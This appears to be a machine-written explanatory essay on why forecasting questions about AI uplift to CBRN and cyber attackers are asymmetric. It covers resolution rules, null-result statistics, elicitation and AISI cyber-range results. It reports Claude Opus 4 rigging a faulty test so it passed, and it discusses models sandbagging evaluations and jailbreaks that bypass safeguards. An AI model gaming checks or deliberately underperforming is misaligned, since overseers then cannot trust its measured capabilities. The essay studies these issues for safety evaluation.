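# Proving and ruling out AI help to attackers: the asymmetry in forecasting questions

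## What a forecasting question about AI help to attackers asks

Large AI models can explain virology, correct a laboratory protocol and find flaws in software. The same abilities could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and governments, AI developers and researchers want to know how much. Part of the answer comes from experiments, and part from forecasting sites, where people put probabilities on questions such as whether AI will make biological attacks easier by a certain date. These questions are asymmetric because one good demonstration can show that a model helps attackers, but no number of failed tests can show that it doesn't.

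### How a forecasting question gets its answer

A forecasting question specifies a future event and a deadline, and forecasters estimate the probability that the event will happen in time. Metaculus, a site with thousands of forecasters, combines their probabilities into a community forecast and scores each user once the outcome is known. Manifold is a market where users buy Yes or No shares with a play currency called mana, and each correct share pays one mana at the end. Manifold's *FAQ* explains that the price of a share is therefore also a forecast, so a Yes share priced at 0.70 mana implies a 70% probability.

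Metaculus and Manifold differ on who settles a question. On Metaculus, any registered user can propose a question, moderators choose and edit the ones that are published, and only administrators can settle them. *Question writing*, the site's guide for authors, tells them not to reserve that decision for themselves. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question normally settles it and may use their own judgement, though moderators can step in when the decision is blatantly wrong. A Manifold author can therefore decide, within limits, what a word like "significant" means in their question.

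Resolution criteria are the written rules for settling a question. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract: careful readers should be able to agree, both before and after the event, on whether the outcome satisfies them. Most questions also have a default outcome, which is the answer if nothing named in the criteria happens by the deadline. The default is usually implicit. For example, if a ship has to dock by Friday for a Yes and doesn't, the answer is No. Some authors state the default explicitly. Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* concerns the danger levels in OpenAI's safety policy. Its author added that if nobody knows of a model past any threshold by 1 January 2030, the question resolves to the option for that case, "to ensure this eventually resolves".

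Metaculus can close a question without a yes or no answer in two ways. It marks the question Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them. Annulment cancels the question, so forecasts on it don't count towards anyone's score. Manifold's equivalent, N/A, returns traders' stakes. Under Manifold's guidance, moderators dealing with unclear criteria first ask the question's author to clarify. If that fails, three moderators try to agree on an interpretation, and they cancel the question only if they can't.

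### What uplift is, and for whom

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in what they can do, from using an AI model rather than other available means. A chatbot that recites a textbook chapter on anthrax passes on dangerous information, but it gives no uplift if the reader could have found the chapter with a search engine. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, defines the baseline for this comparison as whatever an attacker could achieve with ordinary internet search, open literature and community forums.

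Other testers use other baselines, which changes the answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own new model, describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The mean score was 6.6 for the Kimi K3 group and 0.4 for the Beam group. This is evidence about whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from a model that people can already use. It cannot show how much either model helps novices beyond what a search engine would, yet the report concludes that neither gives them material uplift.

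Organisations use the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it to mean any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) uses it to mean bad actors' use of AI for harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, but has applied it to changes from one model version to the next, which involve no human attacker.

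The help that matters also depends on who the attacker is. A novice lacks both facts and the hands-on skill people build over years in the lab, so a model has to guide them through almost every step. An expert already has that skill and may mainly gain speed, or a second opinion when an experiment fails. A state programme has laboratories and trained staff, so the help that matters to it may be ideas. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* reports that Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told The Guardian that AI amplifies existing expertise in, for example, finding genetic changes that make a pathogen more dangerous. Groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose sarin attack on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands, fall somewhere in the middle. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a concern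 that AI tools could lower the barriers for such groups.

A result for one type of attacker does not carry over to another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, describes an unsettled debate over whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or mainly enables novices. Developers' own risk levels distinguish the two, according to *AI and biological risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The definition of "novice" also varies. For their biological trial, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had taken at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but had not finished a degree in the field, which ruled out high-school graduates who had never taken advanced biology. They set no minimum for nuclear scenarios.

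### How developers and institutes test for uplift

The cheapest test is a written exam for the model. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and recent models scored between 55% and 61%. A high score shows what the model knows but doesn't measure uplift, which is about what a person can do with that knowledge. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. Gupta and colleagues consider it valuable for proving that a dangerous capability exists, but a poor basis for judging whether novices as a group gain from the model.

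Measuring that gain requires an uplift trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such evaluations, describes these trials as having people attempt difficult tasks with and without AI. Researchers typically assign participants at random to work with or without it. In the pilot behind *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), one group had ChatGPT o1 and the internet and the other had only the internet, but there were too few participants for a statistically significant result. The choice of tasks makes a large difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based tasks than internet-only controls. Hindustan Times reports that in a trial run by the non-profit Active Site, in which 153 novices did physical laboratory work, four people with a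 model completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group. The study of computer-based tasks is a positive demonstration, a test that shows the uplift in question, at least for those tasks. The Active Site trial produced a null result, meaning that it did not find uplift, though uplift may still exist.

All these tests measure a model together with the effort someone put into using it. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, extra training or larger computing budgets. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) note in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when prompted to reason step by step. Software that lets a model plan its work and call outside tools can improve performance further. The elicitation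 gap is the difference between how well a model performed in a test and how well it would perform with better elicitation, and the test itself does not measure that gap.

Developers' safeguards include training models to refuse harmful requests, running software that detects and blocks suspicious queries, and vetting the people who want access to advanced capabilities. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, for every system it tested, although jailbreaking has become harder over time. Anyone can download and modify open-weight models, so users can remove many of their safeguards entirely. A careful question writer therefore specifies which version of the model counts. Under Manifold's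 question about OpenAI's thresholds, a model counts if it would be High risk without its safeguards.

### A Manifold question about novices and CBRN weapons

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* concerns "high-school educated people" and the period up to 2030. It resolves Yes if at least one of five findings appears by the end of 31 December 2029 (UTC):

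- The UK or US AI safety institute, or the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), declares in so many words that AI has "materially lowered barriers" for non-experts who want to create CBRN threats. The same statement in the International AI Safety Report would also count.
- Peer-reviewed research that a government agency commissioned or helped to write, or an official red-team exercise under a government contract, shows that AI increases what "high-school educated individuals" can do with CBRN weapons.
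- A peer-reviewed study in a prestigious venue, such as *Nature* or the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, shows "extensive evidence" of uplift to non-experts from at least two different models. A study in a lesser venue will do if a high-quality replication follows within two years.
- Official documents record an attack or foiled attempt by someone with "no post-secondary STEM education", and investigators or courts conclude that AI tools "materially enabled the attempt".
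- New AI regulations or export controls "explicitly cite CBRN proliferation risks to non-expert actors as justification".

In mid-September 2025 the market stood at 70%, with very little play money behind the price.

The list only loosely matches its title. The word "significant" does not appear in it. Only the entry on government studies mentions high-school-educated people. Others refer to non-experts, and Amazon's definition of a non-expert includes a biology student halfway through a degree. The entry on regulation does not require uplift. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices towards biological weapons. If legislators regulated for the same reason, the question could resolve Yes before anyone had demonstrated uplift.

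Real events have already come close to the question's wording. In December 2025, AISI wrote that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding", as Transformer reported. The question's author would have to decide whether this counts as materially lowered barriers to CBRN threats. Indian police have investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others used chatbots to look up the production of ricin, a deadly toxin. This case seems to fit the entry on attacks poorly, because a doctor has plenty of scientific education and, according to Digi24, it is unclear whether the AI tools' answers contributed anything.

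Manifold's *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* sets one general standard. A model must make non-experts significantly better at dangerous tasks, beyond what "a somewhat better search engine" would do. The question's author relies on developers' reports or, if those seem untrustworthy, on independent ones. This leaves more to judgement, but a developer's report that its model gives no such help counts as some evidence.

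It would not count under the five-item list, which includes no finding that would resolve the question No. Suppose *Nature* publishes a qualifying study in March 2027. The question's author can resolve it Yes that week, and a later study with the opposite result would not reopen it. Now suppose instead that five careful trials in 2027 all find that novices do no better with AI. The question would stay open, even if AISI stated outright that AI had not lowered the barriers, because a new model, or a better way of using an old one, could still produce a listed finding before the deadline. This is called one-sided resolution, because evidence can resolve the question Yes at any time before the deadline, but No can come only by default when 2030 begins.

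Part of the asymmetry is logical. Uplift exists if one group of people does better with one model, used in one way, than without it. Ruling it out means showing that no model within the question's scope would help any group, with any prompt, tool or jailbreak, including those that nobody has invented yet. Failed trials can make uplift less likely, but they cannot test every case. The rest of the asymmetry comes from how the author drafted the question. The author listed five routes to Yes, but could also have specified what evidence would establish No, or asked about the result of one particular test.

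Metaculus warns question writers about questions with no clear mechanism for resolving No, which can realistically end only in Yes or annulment. It also warns that a high burden of proof, or the research needed to find the evidence, favours No. The Manifold question avoids the first problem because it has a deadline, but the second affects how to interpret a No, which would show only that none of the named institutes, journals, courts or regulators had produced a listed finding in time. Novices might have gained nothing from AI by then, or they might have gained a good deal while nobody ran the right trial or those who ran it kept the result to themselves. Evaluators do withhold some chemical and biological results entirely because they are too sensitive to publish, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

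## Why null results lower the probability of uplift but cannot bring it to zero

### "Can help" and "cannot help"

In logic, the claim that a model can help an attacker is an existential statement, because it is true if at least one combination of user, prompt, tools and budget works. Its denial is a universal statement, because it is true only if every combination fails.

The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on an asymmetry between verifying and refuting statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no number of observations can verify a universal statement, but one genuine counterexample refutes it, as a black swan refutes "all swans are white". An existential statement can be verified by one example but not refuted by a failure to find one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example of unicorns: someone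 who fails to see one in a particular place has not shown that there are none anywhere else. Similarly, a null result from an uplift trial is evidence about only one group of people using one model in one way.

By Popper's standard, the claim that a model cannot help attackers is more scientific than the claim that it can, because it rules something out. Popper put the law of conservation of energy in the same form, as the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine. He thought such claims earn credit by surviving serious attempts to refute them, but not that survival makes them more likely to be true. Forecasters cannot follow him here, because they have to estimate the probability of uplift. He also accepted that an apparent counterexample can come from bias or faulty measurement, so in practice one positive result does not always settle whether a model helps attackers.

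### Lower bounds without upper bounds

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. Completing a task in a test sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but failing one does not set an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell how large the elicitation gap is. Barnett and Thiergart cite a model that became far better at exploiting software flaws once researchers built new tools around it. Testing the parts of a dangerous task separately does not solve the problem either, because a model that falls short on several of them might pick up what it lacks from material in the prompt.

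Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model's failure to show a capability in tests is not strong evidence that it lacks the capability. This goes further than the logical point that failure does not prove inability, and whether it holds depends on how good the tests are. They relax the claim for misuse by humans, where the only capabilities that matter are ones that humans can draw out. Evaluators who were better than attackers at finding dangerous uses could, in principle, assess that risk. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a state, and that evaluators lose most of their advantage if a model's weights leak or its developer publishes them. In 2024 they thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations would miss important threats or fail to bring out what models could do.

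Another researcher, Righetti, describes the opposite asymmetry. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Righetti holds that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous.

Both asymmetries can hold, because Righetti's depends on the test being easier than the real task, as tests of biological uplift often are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that nobody can check directly whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with AI, but testers can check whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. If the model can't help with the exam even after testers try hard to get it to, it would be surprising if it could help with the weapon. Developers also leave a safety buffer by choosing a test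 result that they judge to be some months of progress, or some amount of computing power, short of the dangerous level. A model's failure on the test is therefore informative, provided that the exam covers something an attacker needs and that the testers tried hard.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) accepts the lower-bound argument but still uses null results to judge whether a model can be released. Under its approach, a model is likely safe to release, even with open weights, if it shows no dangerous capability without its safeguards and reliably refuses dangerous requests with them. These positions are consistent because a developer deciding on a release needs the risk to be low enough, which is a weaker standard than proof. AISI has similarly stated that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

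### A mathematical model of missed danger

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) offer a simple model of how likely a set of tests is to miss a real danger. They put danger on a single scale, for instance from 0 to 10, and arrange the tests along it by the severity of what each can detect. An AI system has a true level of danger, which the testers don't know. Around each level y, the tests have a sensitivity r(y), the rate at which they detect that a system can reach that level. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger. Bova and colleagues rule out false positives for simplicity, so the estimate can fall below the true level but never exceed it.

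Suppose a system is already past a threshold that a regulator cares about. The probability that the tests miss this is e^(−A), where A is the area under the sensitivity curve between the threshold and the system's true level. A miss is less likely when the tests are more sensitive or the system is further past the threshold, because both make the area larger.

Bova and colleagues use invented cases to show how the chance of a miss depends on test sensitivity. With the threshold at level 5 and a modest, constant sensitivity of 0.5, the area under the sensitivity curve between levels 5 and 10 is 2.5, and the chance of never detecting the crossing is e^(−2.5), or about 0.08. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 from level 6, as might happen if nobody had paid for harder tests, the area shrinks to 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to 0.4. If the threshold is instead above the level where sensitivity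 drops, the chance of a miss is above 0.8.

In all three cases the testers could report "we found no danger above the threshold", but the report would be much weaker evidence in the last case than in the first. To know which case they are in, the testers need the test sensitivity, r(y). Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer sensitivities from the published evaluations of two testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR. They leave open the problem of finding a matching estimator for the upper bound, which could rule out levels of danger. They expect it to need only a minor variation of their method, but it too would depend on how sensitive the tests are.

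### What zero successes can rule out

Testers can calculate how likely a run of failures would be at a given success rate. Suppose ten novices attempt a laboratory task with a model's help and all ten fail. If each had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the probability of ten failures is (1 − p)^10. If p is 10%, this is 35%, so ten failures would be unremarkable. If p is 50%, it is about 0.1%, which makes such a high success rate hard to believe.

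The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the observed n failures in a row would have had a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 26% for ten runs.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound at roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the seminal discussion of the zero-event problem in 1983. Researchers use the rule mostly in medicine, for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and it is noticeably less accurate for smaller ones. For 99% confidence, the general formula in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022)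 gives about 4.6/n.

| Runs, all failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

The upper bound on a probability shrinks with every failure but never reaches zero. According to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), a long run of failures can support the claim that a probability is below some chosen limit, but not that it is zero. Low limits also require many trials. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which concerns false alarms in software that detects AI-written text, calculates that a bound below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a single event. That is nearly twenty times the number of people in the Active Site trial.

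The same formula also gives an upper limit on uplift. If people with the model succeed at most 26% of the time, the model cannot add more than 26 percentage points to their chances. This works only when nobody in the AI group succeeds. When a few people succeed both with and without AI, researchers have to compare the two rates, which usually takes many more participants.

The bound holds only if the runs are independent and the failures are real, and both conditions are easy to break. *Two Conformal Constructions* warns that items with a common author or a common origin for their prompts may not be independent. Ten runs by novices who all copy their prompts from the same handout are closer to one independent run than to ten. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells review authors who meet a claim of zero side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they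 studied and for how long. For uplift, the corresponding questions are how much elicitation the testers did and how much time the participants had. Even when both conditions hold, the bound does not cover attackers with better methods than those the trial imitated.

### What repeated null results do to a probability

A 26% upper bound means that success rates up to 26% fit the data. It is not the probability that the model helps at all, which is what a forecaster wants to know. To estimate that probability, the forecaster needs a starting probability, or prior, and Bayes' rule for updating it.

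Suppose that half of 1,000 models give uplift and forecasters can't tell which. A test has a sensitivity of 60%, meaning that it detects uplift in 60% of the models that give it, and for simplicity it never gives a false positive. It detects uplift in 300 of the 500 models that give it and misses the other 200. The 500 models that don't give uplift all produce null results. So 200 of the 700 null results come from models that give uplift, and the probability of uplift after one null result is 200/700, or 29%.

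A second test, independent of the first, misses 40% of the 200, leaving 80 out of 580, or 14%. A third such test leaves 32 out of 532, or 6%. After n null results the probability is 0.4^n / (1 + 0.4^n). This never reaches zero, but ten null results bring it to about one in 10,000, and few forecasters would object to rounding that to zero.

The weak point is the assumption that the tests are independent. Different teams often use similar prompts, recruits and time limits, and they may all lack a technique that nobody has invented yet. A model's uplift might depend on something they all lack, in which case every current test would miss it. Bova and colleagues' model leaves out this shared blind spot because their derivation assumes that failing the harder tests gives no information about whether a system would pass an easier one.

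Suppose there is a 30% chance that, if a model gives uplift, the uplift lies in the blind spot. Then no test can detect the uplift in 150 of the 500 models that give it. The tests work as before on the other 350, missing 140 after one round, 56 after two and about 22 after three. After three null results, 172 of the 672 remaining models give uplift, or 26%. With more rounds, the number missed among the 350 approaches zero, but the 150 remain undetected, so the probability cannot fall below 150/650, or 23%. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood of n null results given uplift is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4^n, and the first term doesn't depend on n.

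| Null results | Probability of uplift, independent tests | With a 30% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 37% |
| 2 | 14% | 29% |
| 3 | 6% | 26% |
| 5 | 1% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 23% |

A shared blind spot weakens the evidence from repeated null results even when the tests' average sensitivity stays the same, because the tests fail together. Adding the blind spot lowers overall sensitivity from 60% to 42%, but if sensitivity outside it rises to 86%, the average returns to 60%. One null result then leaves the probability of uplift at 29%, the same as without a blind spot, but three leave it at 23% instead of 6%. Stronger tests of the same kind don't solve this problem, because they share the blind spot.

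A test with different weaknesses would help more than another of the same kind. After three null results have brought the probability of uplift to 26%, a fourth from the same kind of test would lower it only to 24%. A null result from a test that also had a 60% chance of detecting uplift in the earlier tests' blind spot would lower it to 12%.

The 30% chance of a blind spot is a judgement, like the prior. If it were 50%, the floor would be 33%. If the forecaster kept the 30% but started from a prior of 10% instead of 50%, the floor would be 3%. So null results can leave uplift unlikely, but further tests of the same kind cannot settle a disagreement about what all of them miss.

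Null results can be strong evidence when the harm, if present, would probably have shown up by now, and they are sometimes stronger evidence than a positive result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a benchmark of 520 prompts used to test whether a model produces harmful output at some elevated rate or at half that rate. If the elevated rate is 1%, we would expect about five harmful outputs, and finding none lowers a 50% belief in that rate to about 7%. On a logarithmic scale, this is 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output would provide. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, finding none lowers the belief only to about 44%, and a single harmful output would be stronger evidence.

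Kaur also says that a null result is almost no evidence about whether a model is capable of an output under any elicitation, however many prompts the testers run. That seems right for a fixed list of prompts and a rare harm, but it is too strong for a test that would have a good chance of finding the capability if it were there, such as the one with 60% sensitivity above. Kaur's own extension to skilled red teaming supports this. In an illustrative case, a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts from a passive benchmark looking for a one-in-a-thousand harm. Putting more skill into a test can therefore be a more efficient way to make a null result informative than adding prompts.

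### Is a claim that nothing can refute empty?

A sceptic might object that if no result can refute the claim that AI gives uplift, the claim has no content, and the forecaster who stays at 23% after ten failed trials is ignoring the evidence. Popper made a similar complaint about psychoanalysis, which he thought predicted nothing about human behaviour because it could explain any behaviour.

The objection succeeds against the broadest version of the claim, that some AI model will help some attacker at some time, because no number of failures could refute it. But Popper did not consider unfalsifiable claims meaningless, and he thought they could become scientific once someone worked out how to test them. His example was Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, which astronomers at first had no way to test.

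Uplift claims become testable when they are limited. Popper's examples of statements that evidence can settle are limited to a place and a time, such as "there is a perpetual motion machine in this particular region". An uplift claim can similarly specify the user, the budget and the date, for example "At least one in five adults with no biology training, given Model X as it stood on 1 March 2027, £5,000 and eight weeks, will complete this laboratory task." If that were true, the chance of fourteen such people all failing would be less than 5%, so a trial in which all fourteen fail refutes the claim by the usual statistical standard.

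The "one in five" matters as much as the limits. A claim that at least one adult in the country could do it under those conditions could in principle be refuted, but only by testing nearly every adult. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about crime. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglary, that is much better evidence that there were none than the same report from 10%. Uplift trials sample a tiny fraction of the possible users and prompts, so they can refute claims about how often people succeed but not claims that somebody could.

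Popper also insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", and this applies to safety claims too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers asked for the argument to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it, and they could not tell whether it covered the model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory. An inability claim that leaves out its scope and what would refute it is as hard to test as the sceptic's version of the uplift claim.

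The sceptic has a better case against people who excuse each null result after the fact. Popper distinguished between rescuing a theory from a failed prediction with an excuse that produces a new prediction and rescuing it with an ad hoc excuse that doesn't. When Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's laws, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and found Neptune there in 1846. "The testers didn't get the best out of the model" is a respectable excuse if the person who says it names a method that would do better and is willing to see it tried. Otherwise the excuse is ad hoc, and the person has chosen the 30% blind spot to protect the forecast.

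### When elicitation can put a ceiling on risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a paper from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, sets out the conditions under which a model's failure on tests would justify an upper bound on risk. The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a test task that resembles the harmful one, gets the best performance it can on that task, and extrapolates to the real harm. The result is an upper bound if everyone and everything in the test is at least as dangerous as what it stands in for. A red team stands in for human attackers, and a version of the model adjusted to show its full ability stands in for the model they would use.

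For the human side, Redwood requires a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change, and a red team more capable than the attackers it represents. The second requirement is fairly easy to check by comparing the two groups' labour and skill. In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors represent lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are probably more skilled, and both groups can read about any better technique that outsiders publish. Comparing a red team with a state is much harder because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, information about states' capabilities is classified.

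Treating the deployment as fixed is a reasonable approximation when a model runs on its developer's own servers. Unless someone steals the model, the developer can repeat the tests as techniques improve and respond if the results get worse. The approximation fails for open-weight models, because users can keep modifying them for years and no red team can try everything the whole research community will.

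The assumptions about the model itself are harder to verify. A model might sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse in a test than it could. Redwood considers two ways of dealing with this. Developers can train a version that helps with every request, including dangerous ones, or they can train the model directly on the dangerous task. Either works only if three things are true:

- A model that would hold back in the test also holds back on some of the training examples, so that training has something to correct.
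- The people or examples guiding the training can tell a poor performance from the model's best.
- Training actually removes the behaviour, and does so on the test as well as on the examples.

Each can fail without anyone noticing. A model might hold back only on a few especially important tasks that never come up in training. If the model's best methods are unlike anything a person would try, human graders might not recognise a poor effort, and examples written by humans would teach it a worse method than its own. Even honest models can underperform if training has taught them to imitate people.

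Developers can test their methods by building a model that deliberately hides an ability and checking whether the methods recover it. Redwood regards success across several varied examples as fairly strong evidence, but notes that a model that learned to hold back by itself might do so by a different mechanism, and that this kind of test only covers abilities researchers already know how to observe. The Redwood post's author thought models at the time were not capable enough for targeted sandbagging. By 2026, Kaur was treating strategic underperformance in tests as more than a hypothetical risk.

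Extrapolation, the last step, is also hard to check for biological and chemical weapons, because nobody can run the real task to see whether the substitute predicted it. A forecaster can look up a red team's size, budget and model version, but has to include doubts about hidden underperformance, undiscovered techniques and poor substitute tasks in the estimate of a shared blind spot. A developer that published convincing rehearsals and used several unrelated methods might persuade a forecaster to cut that estimate from 30% to 10%. With a 50% prior, the floor on the probability of uplift would then drop from 23% to 9%.

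## When a single positive result is enough

A single positive result is enough only if it is real, not a product of luck or a faulty test, and reaches the level the question specifies. Someone must also have compared it with what people can do without the model, because otherwise it shows ability but not uplift. These conditions are much easier to meet when a computer can check the result than when the result is an average from a trial with people.

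### What one completed run proves

AISI tests models' hacking abilities on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In a range called The Last Ones, the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, such as finding the machines on the network, stealing credentials and moving from one machine to the next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that testers score progress by nine milestones, so nobody has to judge whether an attack was impressive.

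AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts. No model had completed all 32 before. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across the 10 attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

One of those three runs would have been enough to prove that the model could complete the attack. A model without the ability would have almost no chance of completing 32 connected steps by luck, and the seven failures don't disprove the ability. They matter for estimating how often the model succeeds, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

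In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least as large as this apparent doubling would still appear in more than a third of such comparisons. Better evidence of improvement comes from AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which the newer checkpoint solved in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one had not solved at all.

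According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results for the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5. Equally careful testers could therefore give different answers to a forecasting question that mentions "Claude Mythos Preview" without saying which version.

An automated check can also pass for the wrong reason. Anthropic's 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models, which reports how the company tested them, includes a transcript in which Claude Opus 4 encountered a software test that wrongly expected an error. The model worked around the test by writing code that detected when it was running and produced the error only then, so the test passed. *AI and biological risk* describes a different fault: models scored too highly on some of Anthropic's computational biology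 tasks because they could recall answers they were supposed to work out. Someone therefore has to read the record of how a model completed a run before accepting it as proof.

A test AISI published in December 2026 shows why the details matter. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An infrastructure fault cut one other run short.

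Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports a mistake in the set-up. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first compromising the machines on the outside of the network. They still had no login credentials and had to find their own way to administrative control. The result therefore proves that these models can take over such a network from a position inside it, but a question about breaking in from outside would remain open. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

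### What the network attacks leave open about human attackers

None of these tests involved a human attacker. AISI's comparison for The Last Ones is an estimate that people would need 20 hours to complete it, not a timed comparison of one group with the model and another without. For Zero Energy, Help Net Security states that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

We don't need a control group of novices to know that someone who couldn't complete one step alone would gain a great deal from software that completes all 32. An autonomous attack is therefore stronger evidence of uplift than a high exam score, but it covers only the part of the attack that the model performed. AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. A real novice would have to find a way in, or get the model to find one, and would also have to get past the developer's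 safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so its results don't describe the models as the public uses them.

The defences were also weaker than those many attackers would face. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond. AISI concluded from the April test that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once someone had gained access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

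After the December test, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

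Experts could carry out such attacks anyway, so uplift would mostly save them time and labour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which is cheap compared with hiring a specialist for two days. Whether that low cost counts depends on the question's wording. AISI's April result settles a question about whether any model will complete The Last Ones. The same result is strong evidence for Yes on whether AI gives criminals a meaningful advantage, but the question's author would have to decide how much of the remaining gap matters.

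### The Claude Opus 4 trial

A trial with people produces an average for each group, and the group with AI can do better just because it happened to include more able people. Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 illustrates this problem and the difficulty of choosing a threshold.

Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

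| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

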